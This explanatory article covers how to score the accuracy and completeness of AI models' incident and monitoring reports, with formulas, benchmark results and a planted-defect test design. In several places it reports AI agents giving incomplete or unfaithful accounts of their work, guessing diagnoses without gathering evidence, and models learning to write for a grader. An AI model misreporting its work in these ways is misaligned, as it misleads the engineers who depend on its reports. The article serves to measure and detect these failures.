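An organisation that relies on an assistant needs to know how often the assistant's reports are wrong, in what way, and whether a new model or prompt has improved them. Checking whether a few reports look right isn't enough, because "17 servers are affected" looks fine even when the number is wrong. A useful score counts false claims and missing facts separately, since a report can have one problem without the other.

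### A scoring procedure

The grader can be a person, a program or a language model. The procedure is the same:

1. Split the report into single claims. "The scanner examined 340 servers and found 50 vulnerable" contains two.
2. Check each claim against the stored results of the tool calls.
3. List the facts that a correct answer needs, using the original data and not the report.
4. Count how many of those facts the report contains.
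5. Check whether the report disclosed the gaps in its data.

It helps to settle the list of claims before anyone checks them. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial agents, gives its auditing agent a finished list and forbids it to merge, delete or rewrite any claim. Every claim must appear exactly once in the result, so the auditor can't improve a score by skipping difficult claims. The auditor also reads the whole question and response first, because a claim such as "the others are fine" can't be understood on its own.

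The grader shouldn't accept the assistant's description of its own work as evidence. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) requires judges to have at least one piece of verified evidence before giving credit, and evidence of what the agent did must come from the record of the run. Judges, like assistants, can mistake a failed search for a true zero, so finding no matches in that record doesn't prove that the agent never took the action.

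The list of required facts should be ready before the grader reads the report, because the report may otherwise influence what goes on the list. For the server question, a short program can produce the list by querying the scanner's database directly. For a failure, somebody has to know the true cause, either from a past incident or because engineers introduced the fault on purpose.

### The formulas and the 400 servers

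Three of the measures are simple fractions:

claim precision = supported claims ÷ checkable claims

completeness = required facts in the report ÷ required facts

coverage = systems examined ÷ systems in question

Claim precision is the faithfulness fraction from the start, and researchers often call completeness "recall". Here are the scores for a report that states "17 servers are affected" and names them:

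| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claim precision, named servers | 17 ÷ 17 | 100% |
| Completeness, known affected servers | 17 ÷ 50 | 34% |
| Coverage of the scan | 340 ÷ 400 | 85% |
| Gaps disclosed | no mention of the 60 unscanned servers | no |

The sentence also falsely implies that only 17 servers are affected, when the scanner found the vulnerable version on 33 others. This error lowers a faithfulness score slightly or not at all. If the model received all 50 records, the total is one unsupported claim among 18, and claim precision is still 94%. If the model received only 17 records, they support the total too, and the score is 100%. A team that accepts every report above 90% would accept this one in both cases.

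Completeness alone is just as misleading. A report that lists all 400 servers as affected has 100% completeness, but the data support only 50 of its 400 claims, or 12.5%. The sound report from the previous section, with all 50 servers attached, scores 100% on both measures. Its coverage is still 85%, because better wording can't make up for missing scans. The grader should therefore hold the assistant responsible for disclosing the gap and the organisation responsible for closing it.

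Disclosure of gaps in the data needs its own check because an average score can hide an omission. If the 60 unscanned servers count as one more fact on the list, a report that names all 50 vulnerable servers but doesn't mention the unscanned ones still scores 50 out of 51, or 98%.

Confidence scores need many reports. For reports with about the same stated confidence,

calibration error = | average stated confidence − share of reports that were right |

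If an assistant gives 100 reports a score of 0.9 and 60 of them are right, the error is 0.3. With a range of scores, the grader calculates the error for each group of similar scores and averages the groups, weighted by size. An assistant could get a perfect result by giving every report 0.6, although the scores would then be no help in deciding which reports to check. The Brier score also rewards telling good reports from bad ones:

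Brier score = average of (stated confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a correct report and 0 for a wrong one, and lower scores are better. In this example, stating a confidence of 0.9 every time gives a score of 0.33, stating 0.6 every time gives 0.24, and stating 1 for every correct report and 0 for every wrong one gives 0. Both measures depend on what counts as correct. An organisation that ignores omissions would count "17 servers are affected" as a success, and its assistant would seem well calibrated when it wasn't.

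### True to the tool results, but false

*AgenticFinBench* gives each claim two verdicts. A claim is grounded or ungrounded, depending on whether the agent's records support it, and separately it is verified, unverified or refuted as a matter of fact. Applied to the servers, this gives combinations that a single score would blur together:

| Claim | In the agent's records | In fact |
|---|---|---|
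| web-014 is affected | grounded | verified |
| 17 servers are affected in total, when only 17 records arrived | grounded | refuted |
| The vendor has released a fix, from the model's memory | ungrounded | verified |
| The unscanned servers are safe | ungrounded | unverified |

A checker that reads the same incomplete result as the assistant will miss the error in the second row. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) tested this with 40 tool responses that hid a limitation and 40 that disclosed it. In one case, the assistant was asked how many documents in an archive date from 1920. The search tool returned 20 entries with the message "Found 20 document(s)", and the assistant answered that these were all of them. Models that checked such answers reversed their verdicts in most cases when they saw the tool response that disclosed the limitation. Cases about provenance, meaning where data came from,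 were a partial exception.

So the checker needs more than the text the assistant received. If the harness also supplies its own counts, such as 17 records returned out of 50 expected, the checker can refute the total. Separating the assistant's mistakes from the tools' mistakes requires checking the report against both the text and the counts, since never receiving 33 of the records is a different fault from ignoring them.

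### Entailment and citation checks

An entailment checker is a model, often a small one, that estimates whether one text follows from another. *Faithful by Design* (2026) used one to score 1,800 clinical trial summaries written by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The checker compared each sentence with the trial's record, and the faithfulness score was the share of sentences with an entailment probability above 0.5. A checker this small needs little enough computation to run on every report an assistant writes.

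This sentence-by-sentence check never looks for missing facts, because an omitted fact has no sentence to check. A sentence that contains one true claim and one false claim gets a single score, and a sentence at 0.51 counts the same as one at 0.99. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026) similarly criticises an earlier checker, FactCC, because its yes-or-no verdicts can't distinguish a mild paraphrase from a complete fabrication. *Faithful by Design* also skipped sentences of fewer than ten characters, which is sensible for clinical summaries but would leave a monitoring report containing only "None." unscored. Ordinary code can check a count or a server name exactly, so there is little reason to use a language model for those claims.

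Citation checks ask whether the cited record supports the sentence that cites it. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) gives the usual formula:

citation support = supporting citations ÷ all citations

The denominator contains only citations, so a report with one well-cited sentence and nine uncited ones scores 100%. A grader can fix this by also measuring the share of claims that have a citation, but neither figure would reveal the 33 missing servers.

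### Lists of required facts

Scoring answers by the facts they should include began in the question-answering competitions of TREC, a long-running series of evaluations of search systems. *NuggetIndex* (2026) recounts that assessors scored each answer by how many of these facts, called "information nuggets", it contained. Language models now do much of this grading, which *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes as the standard way to measure the relevance of long answers.

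*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) describes a scheme in which a model labels each fact as vital or okay to have, then marks whether the answer supports it fully, partially or not at all. For the payment failure, the bad query would be vital, and the checkout deployment that engineers ruled out might be okay. A report that blamed "a database problem" would get partial credit for the bad query.

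A required-fact score is only as good as its list of facts, and it doesn't penalise false statements that aren't on the list. This is why the list of all 400 servers scores so well. Assistants can also learn to write for the test. CRUCIBLE, the system introduced in *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, builds its own bank of nuggets and uses it to decide what to include. It clearly beat its rival GINGER on both nugget recall and citation support. A monitoring harness could similarly draw up a checklist before the model writes. But if the writer's and grader's lists came from the same model, both might omit the same facts, and the score would be too high.

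*APTInvestBench*, the test with simulated break-ins, applied this method to system data. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) checked answers for both required facts and false statements. People listed the essential facts for each of about 1,500 questions about images. An answer counted as accurate only if it covered those facts and contradicted nothing.

| Model | Covered the facts | No contradiction | Both |
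|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.7% | 58.8% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.4% | 57.3% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5 | 59.9% | 64.7% | 44.1% |
| Grok 4 | 57.8% | 32.0% | 25.7% |

Gemini 3 Pro beats GPT-5 by 8.5 points on coverage of the facts but loses by 7.4 on contradictions, so their ranking would depend on which of the two a benchmark measured. The coverage judge was also lenient about omissions. When the researchers compared it with people, they counted an answer as covering the facts if it included more than half of them. By that rule, a report that named 26 of the 50 vulnerable servers would pass. An engineer patching servers needs the full list, though partial coverage may be acceptable in a description of a photograph.

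### Changing the source to find omissions

An omission leaves nothing in the report to inspect, so *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) replaces a fact in the source with a plausible alternative and measures whether the unchanged summary becomes less likely.

A language model assigns a probability to each token in a text, given what came before. The method averages the logarithms of these probabilities over the summary, once with the original source and once with the altered one:

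change = average log-probability with the original source − average log-probability with the altered source

If a tester changes a tool result from 60 unscanned servers to 12, a report that mentions the 60 now conflicts with its source and should become less likely. The likelihood of a report that omits the unscanned servers should stay about the same, so a small change in likelihood suggests an omission. Averaging the results over up to three alternatives for each fact makes the score depend less on the choice of replacement.

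The researchers tested this on 80 pairs of summaries of meeting transcripts. The summaries in each pair were identical except that one contained a chosen fact and the other omitted it or made it vaguer. For example, one described "nearly three quarters" of primary schools as doing well, and the other "a large share". They measured success with AUROC, the probability that the method gives a higher omission score to a randomly chosen summary without its fact than to a randomly chosen one with it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

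With four open-weight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, the method scored 0.764 to 0.825. The best checker that only read the text, an entailment model, scored 0.640. To check that the chosen fact was responsible, the researchers used replacements intended for other examples, and the score fell to between 0.533 and 0.553. Deleting an unrelated passage also gave results close to guessing. Deleting the chosen fact worked about as well as replacing it, so carefully chosen replacements may not be necessary.

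However, much of the signal came from the wording. In one case, replacing "simple" with "straightforward" in the source reversed the ranking of the two summaries, although the meaning hadn't changed. When the researchers subtracted the effect of such rewordings, the score dropped to between 0.591 and 0.624. A monitoring report that paraphrases its data could therefore appear to have omitted something.

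The test was also small and artificial. An automatic check found construction defects in 12 of the 80 pairs, though removing them made little difference. Another 16 cases need human review. The method requires access to token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. It did best on quantities, scoring 0.888 on 20 examples with a single replacement, which is encouraging for monitoring data.

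Somebody also has to choose the fact to test, and anyone who knows which fact matters could ask a strong model whether the report contains it. The study didn't compare COVERAGE-TRACE with that approach. The closest method it tested combined a 14-billion-parameter model's verdict with an entailment score and reached 0.622, but a frontier model would probably do much better. For a list of servers, a program that compares names would be better than either. COVERAGE-TRACE seems more useful for qualifications in prose, such as a date or an "at least".

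### How word overlap rewards a wrong cause

An older way to score a text is to count the words it shares with a correct answer. ROUGE-L, a common measure, finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. For example, it can be used to score two explanations of the payment failure against the correct answer, "Payments failed because a query used up the database's connections."

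| Explanation | Correct? | Shared words in order |
|---|---|---|
| Payments failed because a deployment used up the database's connections | no | 9 of 10 |
| Someone launched SQL that exhausted every connection, so customers couldn't pay | yes | 0 of 10 |

The wrong cause scores 0.9 and the right one scores 0.

*CloudIR-Bench* shows this problem in real incidents. The benchmark contains 950 incident reports published by five cloud services, and models must predict the root cause from the title and a summary of the symptoms. In one incident involving file uploads, a model wrongly blamed a generic backend problem instead of a load balancer, but its prediction still scored well on these measures. Explanations of failures often have the form "A due to B", where A is the symptom and B is the cause. The summary already contains A, so a model can repeat it and match many words in the correct answer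 without identifying B.

Measures that compare meaning instead of exact words handle paraphrases better, but they have the same weakness. BERTScore compares words using a language model's internal representation of their meaning. On each of the five services, the top predictions of GPT-4.1 and two open-weight models had average BERTScores of about 79 to 82 out of 100. People who read 375 predicted causes from these models judged only 99 (26.4%) correct, and only 7 of those matched the true cause precisely. A BERTScore of 80 can easily be misread as meaning that 80% of the answers are right.

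This weakness has been known for years. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* cites earlier research by Maynez and colleagues, who found that over 30% of generated summaries contained invented content and that ROUGE scores did not correlate with faithfulness. *CloudIR-Bench* kept the measures so that its results could be compared with those of earlier studies. A grader can avoid the problem in a diagnosis by scoring the component, the type of fault and the start time separately, as OpenRCA does.

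### What faithfulness benchmarks measure

In the grounding part of the FACTS suite, a model receives a request and a document of up to 32,000 tokens, and is told to answer only from the document. An answer passes if the document supports every claim that needs support. In December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of the 15 models in the main results, at 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash at 69.9% and GPT-5 at 69.6%. By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.17%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). The newest models may well score higher.

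Cheng and colleagues noticed that a model could get a high score by saying very little. A model asked why a company's revenue fell in one quarter might answer that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue". That answer is fully grounded but useless, so the benchmark uses a separate check to fail answers that don't properly address the request. The check is aimed at vague answers, so it might not catch "17 servers are affected", which is specific and appears to answer the question.

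Scores from different benchmarks can't be compared directly. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports that on Vectara's leaderboard, the rate of unsupported statements was 6.26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 11.94% for GPT-4.1. On FACTS, which uses different tasks, judges and rules, the same two models failed on about 30% and 54% of answers. Vectara has also replaced an earlier dataset with a larger and harder one, so even its own scores may not be comparable over time.

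Longer answers are also more likely to fail when one unsupported claim fails the whole answer. If each claim has a 98% chance of being supported, independently of the others, an answer with 20 claims passes 67% of the time and one with 50 claims passes 36% of the time. Before comparing its assistant with a published figure, a team should decide whether to measure the share of claims that are supported or the share of reports in which every claim is supported.

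These benchmarks also give the model the right document. They don't test whether it would query the right database or notice that half the records were missing, so a high score is only weak evidence that a monitoring assistant's reports are complete.

### How far to trust an LLM judge

Most of these scores come from LLM judges, which also make mistakes. In Mohammadi's pilot, two judges gave very different error rates for the same answers. *CloudIR-Bench* avoided LLM judges because they tend to favour their own outputs, may lack specialist knowledge and can give different scores on different runs. Cheng and colleagues used judges from two companies to reduce this favouritism.

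The usual way to test a judge is to have people grade a sample of the same answers. The share of verdicts on which they agree is easy to calculate but can be very misleading. Cheng and colleagues compared several judges with human ratings of 320 answers, of which people considered about 79% grounded. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Judge | Agreement with people | Ungrounded answers caught, of 68 | Grounded answers rejected, of 252 | Cohen's kappa |
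|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 78.8% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, older prompt | 80.9% | 10 | 3 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, newer prompt | 75.9% | 33 | 42 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5, newer prompt | 71.6% | 46 | 69 | 0.32 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people most often, but it missed 58 of the 68 ungrounded answers. A judge that approved everything would have done nearly as well by this measure. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

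kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In this test, people approved 78.8% of the answers and Gemini 1.5 Pro approved 95.9%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would approve 0.788 × 0.959 of the answers and both would reject 0.213 × 0.041, which adds up to about 0.764. The observed agreement was 0.809, so kappa is (0.809 − 0.764) ÷ (1 − 0.764), or about 0.19.

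Cheng and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 as judges, which is sensible if the aim is to catch ungrounded answers. But a kappa of about 0.3 is still low, and the two judges are stricter than people, approving about 70% of these answers on average, compared with people's 79%. A model that scores 76% may therefore be more faithful than it seems, and a gap of two or three points between models could come from the judges.

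Kappa depends on how common each verdict is, so the same judge can get a different kappa on a different set of reports. Anyone who publishes a kappa should also publish the counts of missed errors and false alarms.

People also disagree with each other. The two people who extracted causes and remedies for *CloudIR-Bench* had kappas of about 0.9 for three services, but only 0.63 to 0.64 for GitHub and Atlassian, which supplied 573 of the 950 reports. They settled their differences by discussion. Where experts disagree this much, a judge that disagrees with one of them isn't necessarily wrong.

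Small samples make all these figures uncertain. In the Data Agent Benchmark, a person fully agreed with 20 of 30 classifications by GPT-5, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 49% to 81%. Riddell and colleagues' agreement score of 0.92 also comes from 30 assessments. A sample of 30 may not contain the errors that the judge is supposed to find. If 5% of an assistant's claims are unsupported, 30 random claims will include none of them about one time in five, and a judge that approves everything will then agree perfectly with people.

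A better test is to give the judge reports with known errors, including planted omissions, and count how many it catches. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* found that its own checker, FaithDetector, missed some claims and raised false alarms, and recommends using such tools to support human review, not replace it. An organisation that also wants to estimate the overall rate of agreement to within five percentage points needs about 250 verdicts if the rate is near 80%. These should come from many reports, because the 50 server names in one report may all be right or wrong for the same reason.

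## Testing the investigation behind the report

A report can earn full marks for its claims even if the assistant guessed. Suppose the payment database logs the error "too many connections", and the assistant immediately concludes that a badly written query used up the connections. The conclusion is correct, but the assistant reached it without looking for the query.

This matters because the next incident may have a different cause. Perhaps bad queries caused 8 of the company's last 10 incidents with this error, and the payment service caused the other 2 by failing to close its connections. An assistant that always blames a query would score 80% on a test built from those incidents. If the company then limits how many connections a query can take, bad queries will rarely cause the error, and the same assistant will usually be wrong.

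A test can detect such guesses only by examining what the assistant looked at. An investigation reaches evidence closure when the assistant has collected all the observations needed to justify a diagnosis, whether or not the diagnosis is right.

### Recorded faults in Cloud-OpsBench

*Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) scores the diagnosis and the investigation separately. The researchers used Kubernetes, a system for running containers on many machines, to run two demonstration applications, an online shop with 11 services and a train-booking system with 41. They introduced 57 types of fault, including wrong network ports, exhausted quotas and application bugs. Because Kubernetes sometimes works around a fault, an AI agent checked that each fault had taken effect. Of 800 planned faults, 754 produced stable symptoms and went into the benchmark.

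For each fault, the researchers ran 12 diagnostic tools on all the relevant parts of the system and stored the responses, which averaged 599 per case for the shop and 1,708 for the booking system. When an agent later calls a tool, it receives the stored response. The agent still decides where to look, but every agent sees the same incident. In a live system, the same fault can be more severe in one run than in the next, so one agent may do better than another only because its incident was easier.

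However, an agent can get answers only to queries the researchers recorded. For any other query, the tool returns an error or an empty result, and an agent could mistake the empty result for a true zero.

Each case also has a list of facts that the investigation should establish, and a rule for combining them. In one case, nothing could reach the shop's currency service. Kubernetes sends a service's requests to containers with particular labels. Here it was looking for two labels, but the containers had only one of them, so the requests had nowhere to go. The researchers listed four facts:

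- A: the service has no containers to send requests to
- B: it requires the label "env=production"
- C: the containers lack that label
- D: the configuration file shows the mismatch between the required labels and the actual ones

closure = A and (D or (B and C))

An agent can establish most of these facts in several ways. For example, it can find the containers' labels by listing the containers or requesting a description of one. Cases have an average of 3.0 facts, and each fact has an average of 3.1 acceptable sets of evidence. Two experienced auditors independently reviewed every case, and the researchers revised 9.4% of the annotations as a result.

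Agents also get a score for partial evidence, which averages the scores of parts joined by "and" and takes the highest score among those joined by "or". An agent that establishes only A and B scores (1 + 0.5) ÷ 2, or 0.75, without reaching closure. It has found which label the service requires but hasn't checked whether the containers have it. The scoring program uses the tool calls and their results, so an agent gets no credit for claiming to have checked something.

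### Right answers without the evidence

Wang and colleagues tested eleven models in the same simple harness, with up to 20 steps per case. An answer was right if it named both the faulty component and the type of fault. GLM-5.1 did best on the shop, with 78% of cases right, and GPT-5 did best on the booking system, with 68%. The eleven models averaged 59% on the shop and 49% on the booking system.

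GPT-5 gave the right diagnosis without evidence closure, meaning that it lacked some of the required evidence, in 33.1% of the shop cases and 29.4% of the booking cases. It was right in 68% of cases on each system, so 49% of its right answers for the shop and 43% for the booking system lacked some of this evidence. The table shows how this varied between models. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones.

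| Model and system | Right, with closure | Right, without closure | Wrong, with closure | Wrong, without closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shop | about 35% | 33.1% | 3.9% | about 28% |
| GPT-5, booking | about 39% | 29.4% | 1.5% | about 30% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, shop | about 56% | 15.7% | 8.0% | about 20% |
| Qwen3-14B, shop | about 33% | 9.2% | 21.7% | about 36% |

The small model Qwen3-14B, by contrast, often retrieved all the evidence and still gave the wrong answer. Closure measures what evidence reached the model, not whether the model understood it, so it can't replace checking the answer.

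In one case of a right answer without closure, a login service was trying to reach its database on port 34001. The agent saw that connections were refused, confirmed that the address was unreachable, and correctly diagnosed a wrong port. But it never checked which port the database was using (3306). A stopped database could have produced the same refused connections, and an engineer would need the correct port number to fix the problem.

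In another case, the response time of the shop's product catalogue rose from about 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds. The agent correctly answered that the code contained an artificial delay, although it never opened the code. Such guesses are easier in the benchmark than in a real incident, because the benchmark gives agents a list of permitted fault types that includes "artificial delay".

GPT-5 averaged only 5.6 steps on the shop cases, while GLM-5.1 averaged 7.8 and reached closure in 65% of the cases. But more steps don't help if the agent wastes them. Qwen3-8B used 15.8 steps and reached closure in only 19% of cases, and 45% of its tool calls repeated earlier ones.

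The harness also makes a large difference. In a separate comparison with a limit of 50 tool calls, GLM-5.1 reached closure in 38% of booking cases in the simple harness and 81% in Codex, where it used about 60% more text. Its accuracy rose less, from 55% to 67%, so a team that compared only the answers would have missed most of the improvement.

Giving three models examples of past successful investigations into cases with similar symptoms had mixed effects. On the shop cases, average closure rose from 62% to 75% and accuracy from 70% to 79%. On the booking cases, closure rose from 40% to 46%, but accuracy fell from 58% to 56%. Similar symptoms can have different causes, so an example may lead the agent to check the wrong things.

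### Three related benchmarks

*OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could explain how a fault led to its symptoms. The researchers had introduced the faults themselves, so they could trace the effects of each one forwards and record the true path. Across 500 cases and 11 models, agents correctly named at least one faulty service in 76.0% of cases, but connected it to the symptom by a verified path in only 61.5%. They identified the exact set of causes in 20.7%.

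Lu and colleagues also compared agents' explanations of faults with the paths the faults had actually taken. They collected 5,000 runs from ten combinations of model and harness. In each run, the agent named a faulty service and mapped how the fault had spread. Even when agents named the right service, no combination averaged an F1 score above 0.67 for the links between services. In one harness, replacing Qwen3.5-Plus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised accuracy in naming the service from 79.2% to 90.0%, but the link score for correct runs rose only from 0.66 to 0.67.

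Agents drew these maps at the end and didn't have to check each link with a query, so the link score measures the explanation more than the investigation. The researchers therefore also read all 154 wrong runs from that harness. In 54% of Sonnet's wrong runs and 68% of Qwen's, the agent relied on a link between two services without testing it. In 30% of Sonnet's and 44% of Qwen's, it treated missing or unchanging data as a sign of health. The researchers didn't look for these errors in the correct runs, so the figures don't show how often agents make them and still reach the right answer.

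They then built DiagGuard, a harness addition that targets these errors. It raised accuracy on two other benchmarks by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points, depending on the model and harness, so better investigation can also produce more correct answers.

*DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2027) applies the idea to data pipelines in 83 test environments. In one example, a dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million instead of the expected $127 million, with no error message. The cause is a table that supplies the previous day's exchange rates. Two agents name that table. One inspects the rates and the payments and traces how the data reached the dashboard, while the other guesses after reading the revenue figure and a log.

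The benchmark counts a right answer as a lucky guess if the agent inspected fewer than half the items on the path from the cause to the symptom. On average, seven commercial models were right 48% of the time, and 18% of each model's right answers were lucky guesses. The researchers also used this measure to train a model. The share of its right answers that had enough evidence rose from 83.7% to 94.6%, and its accuracy rose from 29.2% to 36.7%.

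| Study | Evidence required | Right answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, GPT-5 | All the required facts | 49% and 43% |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3.5-27B on the shop | All the required facts | 22% |
| Fang and colleagues, 11 models | A verified path from cause to symptom | 19% |
| Kwok and colleagues, 7 models | At least half of the path | 18% |

These rates aren't directly comparable because the tasks, models and definitions of a right answer all differ. Much of the gap may come from how much evidence each benchmark requires. A team that publishes such a rate should therefore also publish the rule it used to judge answers.

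### Whether an expert may skip steps

An experienced engineer may recognise a fault from one log message and go straight to the repair, so it seems unfair to mark an assistant down for doing the same.

Cloud-OpsBench partly answers this objection by accepting alternative sets of evidence, so agents don't have to follow a prescribed route. To check whether the lists had missed valid routes, Wang and colleagues read 100 right answers that lacked closure. In 73, the agent had stopped at a revealing log message or event without tracing it to its source. In 22, its evidence fitted more than one cause. In the other 5, it had established the cause by a valid but unlisted route. Given the sample size, the true share of such cases could be from about 2% to 11%, but even 11% would raise GPT-5's closure rate by less than four percentage points. However, the researchers were judging their own benchmark,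 and a more lenient reader might have accepted some of the 73.

The objection applies more strongly to DataTrace because it accepts only one path per case. Kwok and colleagues acknowledge that it can give too little credit for valid alternative paths. Requiring only half of the path probably reduces the problem.

Alternative evidence doesn't help if the dispute is over whether a fact needs checking. Wang and colleagues argue that engineers must confirm which part is faulty before they change it. This is a good rule when a change is risky or hard to undo, but when it is easy to reverse, as with the feature flag, making the change can be the quickest check. An expert also knows from experience how often a particular message has been misleading, and an assistant may not know this.

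A reasonable compromise is to let the assistant skip a step if it says so in its report. For example, "The error suggests a bad query, but I haven't looked for the query" is honest and may be all an engineer needs in the middle of the night. Cloud-OpsBench can't reward this because its agents submit only a component and a fault type. A team testing full reports can separately grade whether the assistant discloses the steps it skipped.

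### A test with planted defects

A team can build a similar test from its own incidents:

1. Choose a past incident whose cause engineers have confirmed, and save the telemetry, inventory and change history, including some data from before and after the failure.
2. Replace the assistant's live tools with versions that read the saved data.
3. List the facts a good investigation would establish, with the acceptable ways of establishing each one.
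4. Make several copies of the data. Plant one defect in each, and leave one copy intact as a control.
5. Run the assistant repeatedly on every copy, with the same model, instructions and limits.
6. Grade the answer, the disclosure of gaps and the evidence separately.

If the assistant writes its own database queries, the team should save the underlying data instead of prepared responses, because nobody can predict every query. The tools should return an error when a query goes beyond the saved data, so that the assistant doesn't mistake an empty result for a finding.

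These five defects use the payment failure and the server search:

| Defect | Change to the data | What a good report does |
|---|---|---|
| Missing page | The second page of scan results never arrives, but the total of 50 does | Names 25 servers and states that 25 more are missing |
| Timed-out source | Every search of the payment database's logs times out | Presents the bad query as unconfirmed at most |
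| Renamed identifier | The inventory lists "pay-api-7" under a new name | Matches it by serial number or gives the owner as unknown |
| Shifted clock | The database's timestamps are 10 minutes late, so the bad query seems to start at 9:05 | Points out that the same requests appear 10 minutes apart in two systems |
| Coincidental deployment | The change history gains an unrelated deployment at 8:58 | Mentions the deployment without blaming it |

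Each defect must leave a clue. If the team also deletes the total of 50, no model could tell that a page is missing, and the test measures the tools instead of the model. Tests with and without clues are both useful, but the team should count their results separately. Similarly, the data should contain evidence that the deployment did not cause the failures, such as servers with the old version that also fail.

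Planting one defect at a time lets testers attribute a change in the results to that defect. Sehgal and colleagues used their harness this way to study truncated results. *MATERO-RCA* (2026) uses a similar design for simulated industrial systems. Each faulty run has a matching clean run with the same commands, starting conditions and random events, so the two differ only by the fault. Some of its faults, like the defects in the table, change only the recorded data.

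The control also reveals false alarms. An assistant that adds "some data may be missing" to every report would do well on the copies with missing data, but its warning would be false on the control. The fabrication tests by Sethi and colleagues had no such control.

The team has to decide the right answer for each copy in advance, because a defect can change what the right answer is. If the request for the database's logs times out, a report that confidently blames the bad query is correct about the cause but fails on disclosure and evidence. A single combined grade wouldn't show which parts the report got right.

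For the evidence, the team can write a rule like those in Cloud-OpsBench:

closure = the database ran out of connections, and the query started before the payments failed, and (the query held the connections or payments recovered when it stopped)

A program can check this rule against the record of tool calls. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026) uses a looser version for 400 cases, where agents also get credit for citing the key evidence in each kind of telemetry. It argues that grading only the named component can't show whether an agent reasoned from the evidence or had "keyword luck".

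In a saved incident, the assistant can't stop the query to see whether payments recover, unless an engineer did so at the time and the recovery is in the data. Saved incidents also don't include faults that nobody has ever diagnosed.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose that 6 of 120 runs with the timed-out logs produce a report that doesn't mention the gap. The failure rate is 5%, but another 120 runs might give a different figure. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true rates that fit the result:

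(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate of 0.05, n is the 120 runs, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval runs from about 2.3% to 10.5%, so the assistant's true failure rate could be about half or twice the observed rate.

A team that sees no failures in 120 runs still can't rule out a failure rate of about one in 40. If the true rate is r, the chance of 120 runs without a failure is (1 − r)^120, which is 5% when r is about 2.5%. To bring that limit down to 1%, the team would need about 300 runs without a failure.

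The comparison with the control is uncertain too. For example, the control might fail in 1 of 120 runs and the defective copy in 6 of 120. Even if the defect made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in eight.

All these calculations assume that the runs are independent, and repeated runs on one incident usually aren't. Suppose the 120 runs are 6 runs on each of 20 incidents. If the assistant always does the same thing on a given incident, the team has tested only 20 cases, and no failures in 20 cases is consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%. Adding incidents is therefore more informative than adding repeats, although the team needs a few repeats to see how much the results vary.

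With 20 incidents, 6 copies of each and 6 runs per copy, the full test takes 720 runs. In the harness where Lu and colleagues compared two models, a run cost $0.21 on average with Qwen3.5-Plus and $4.64 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. At those prices, 720 runs would cost about $150 with Qwen3.5-Plus or $3,300 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Preparing the incidents and agreeing on the required evidence would probably cost more than the runs.

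### Checks in daily use

A test before launch can't cover later changes to the systems or the model. Google therefore tests its incident agents every night on a changing set of recent real incidents. *AI in SRE*, a white paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues on how the company keeps its services running, describes the process. An LLM judge compares the agents' reasoning and tool calls with reference investigations, while ordinary code checks the proposed fix. A fix counts as correct only if it includes the exact details, such as which program to roll back and to which version.

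Google grades its reference data gold, silver or bronze. Human experts verify the gold labels, programs calibrated against those produce the silver ones, and automatic rules produce the bronze ones. When an engineer marks an incident as under control, the system suggests what fixed it, and the engineer accepts, edits or rejects the suggestion. This saves a lot of work, but a tired engineer may accept a plausible suggestion that is wrong, and the tests would then reward agents for the same mistake.

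Using recent incidents keeps the test relevant but makes scores harder to compare over time, because a lower score may only mean that the latest incidents were harder. Running a fixed set of saved incidents alongside the recent ones would help to show whether the incidents had become harder or the system had become worse.

In a controlled comparison, Google also found that a tool that suggests a likely cause reduced the average time its engineers took to bring an incident under control by 10%. This is good evidence that the suggestions help overall, but it doesn't show how many are right, since engineers may quickly discard the bad ones.

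People also need to review some ordinary reports. If they review only the reports that users complain about, they will rarely see omissions. Google uses stratified sampling, which divides incidents into groups and takes some from each, so that rare kinds aren't missed. The results then need weighting. Suppose an assistant writes 900 reports on minor incidents and 100 on major ones, and reviewers check 30 of each. They find 1 bad report in the first group and 6 in the second. The estimated overall rate is

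0.9 × 1/30 + 0.1 × 6/30 = 5%

Dividing the 7 bad reports by the 60 sampled would give 11.7%, which is too high because major incidents make up half of the sample but only a tenth of all reports. The team should also look at the error rates for major and other incidents separately, since a 20% error rate on major incidents is a serious problem.

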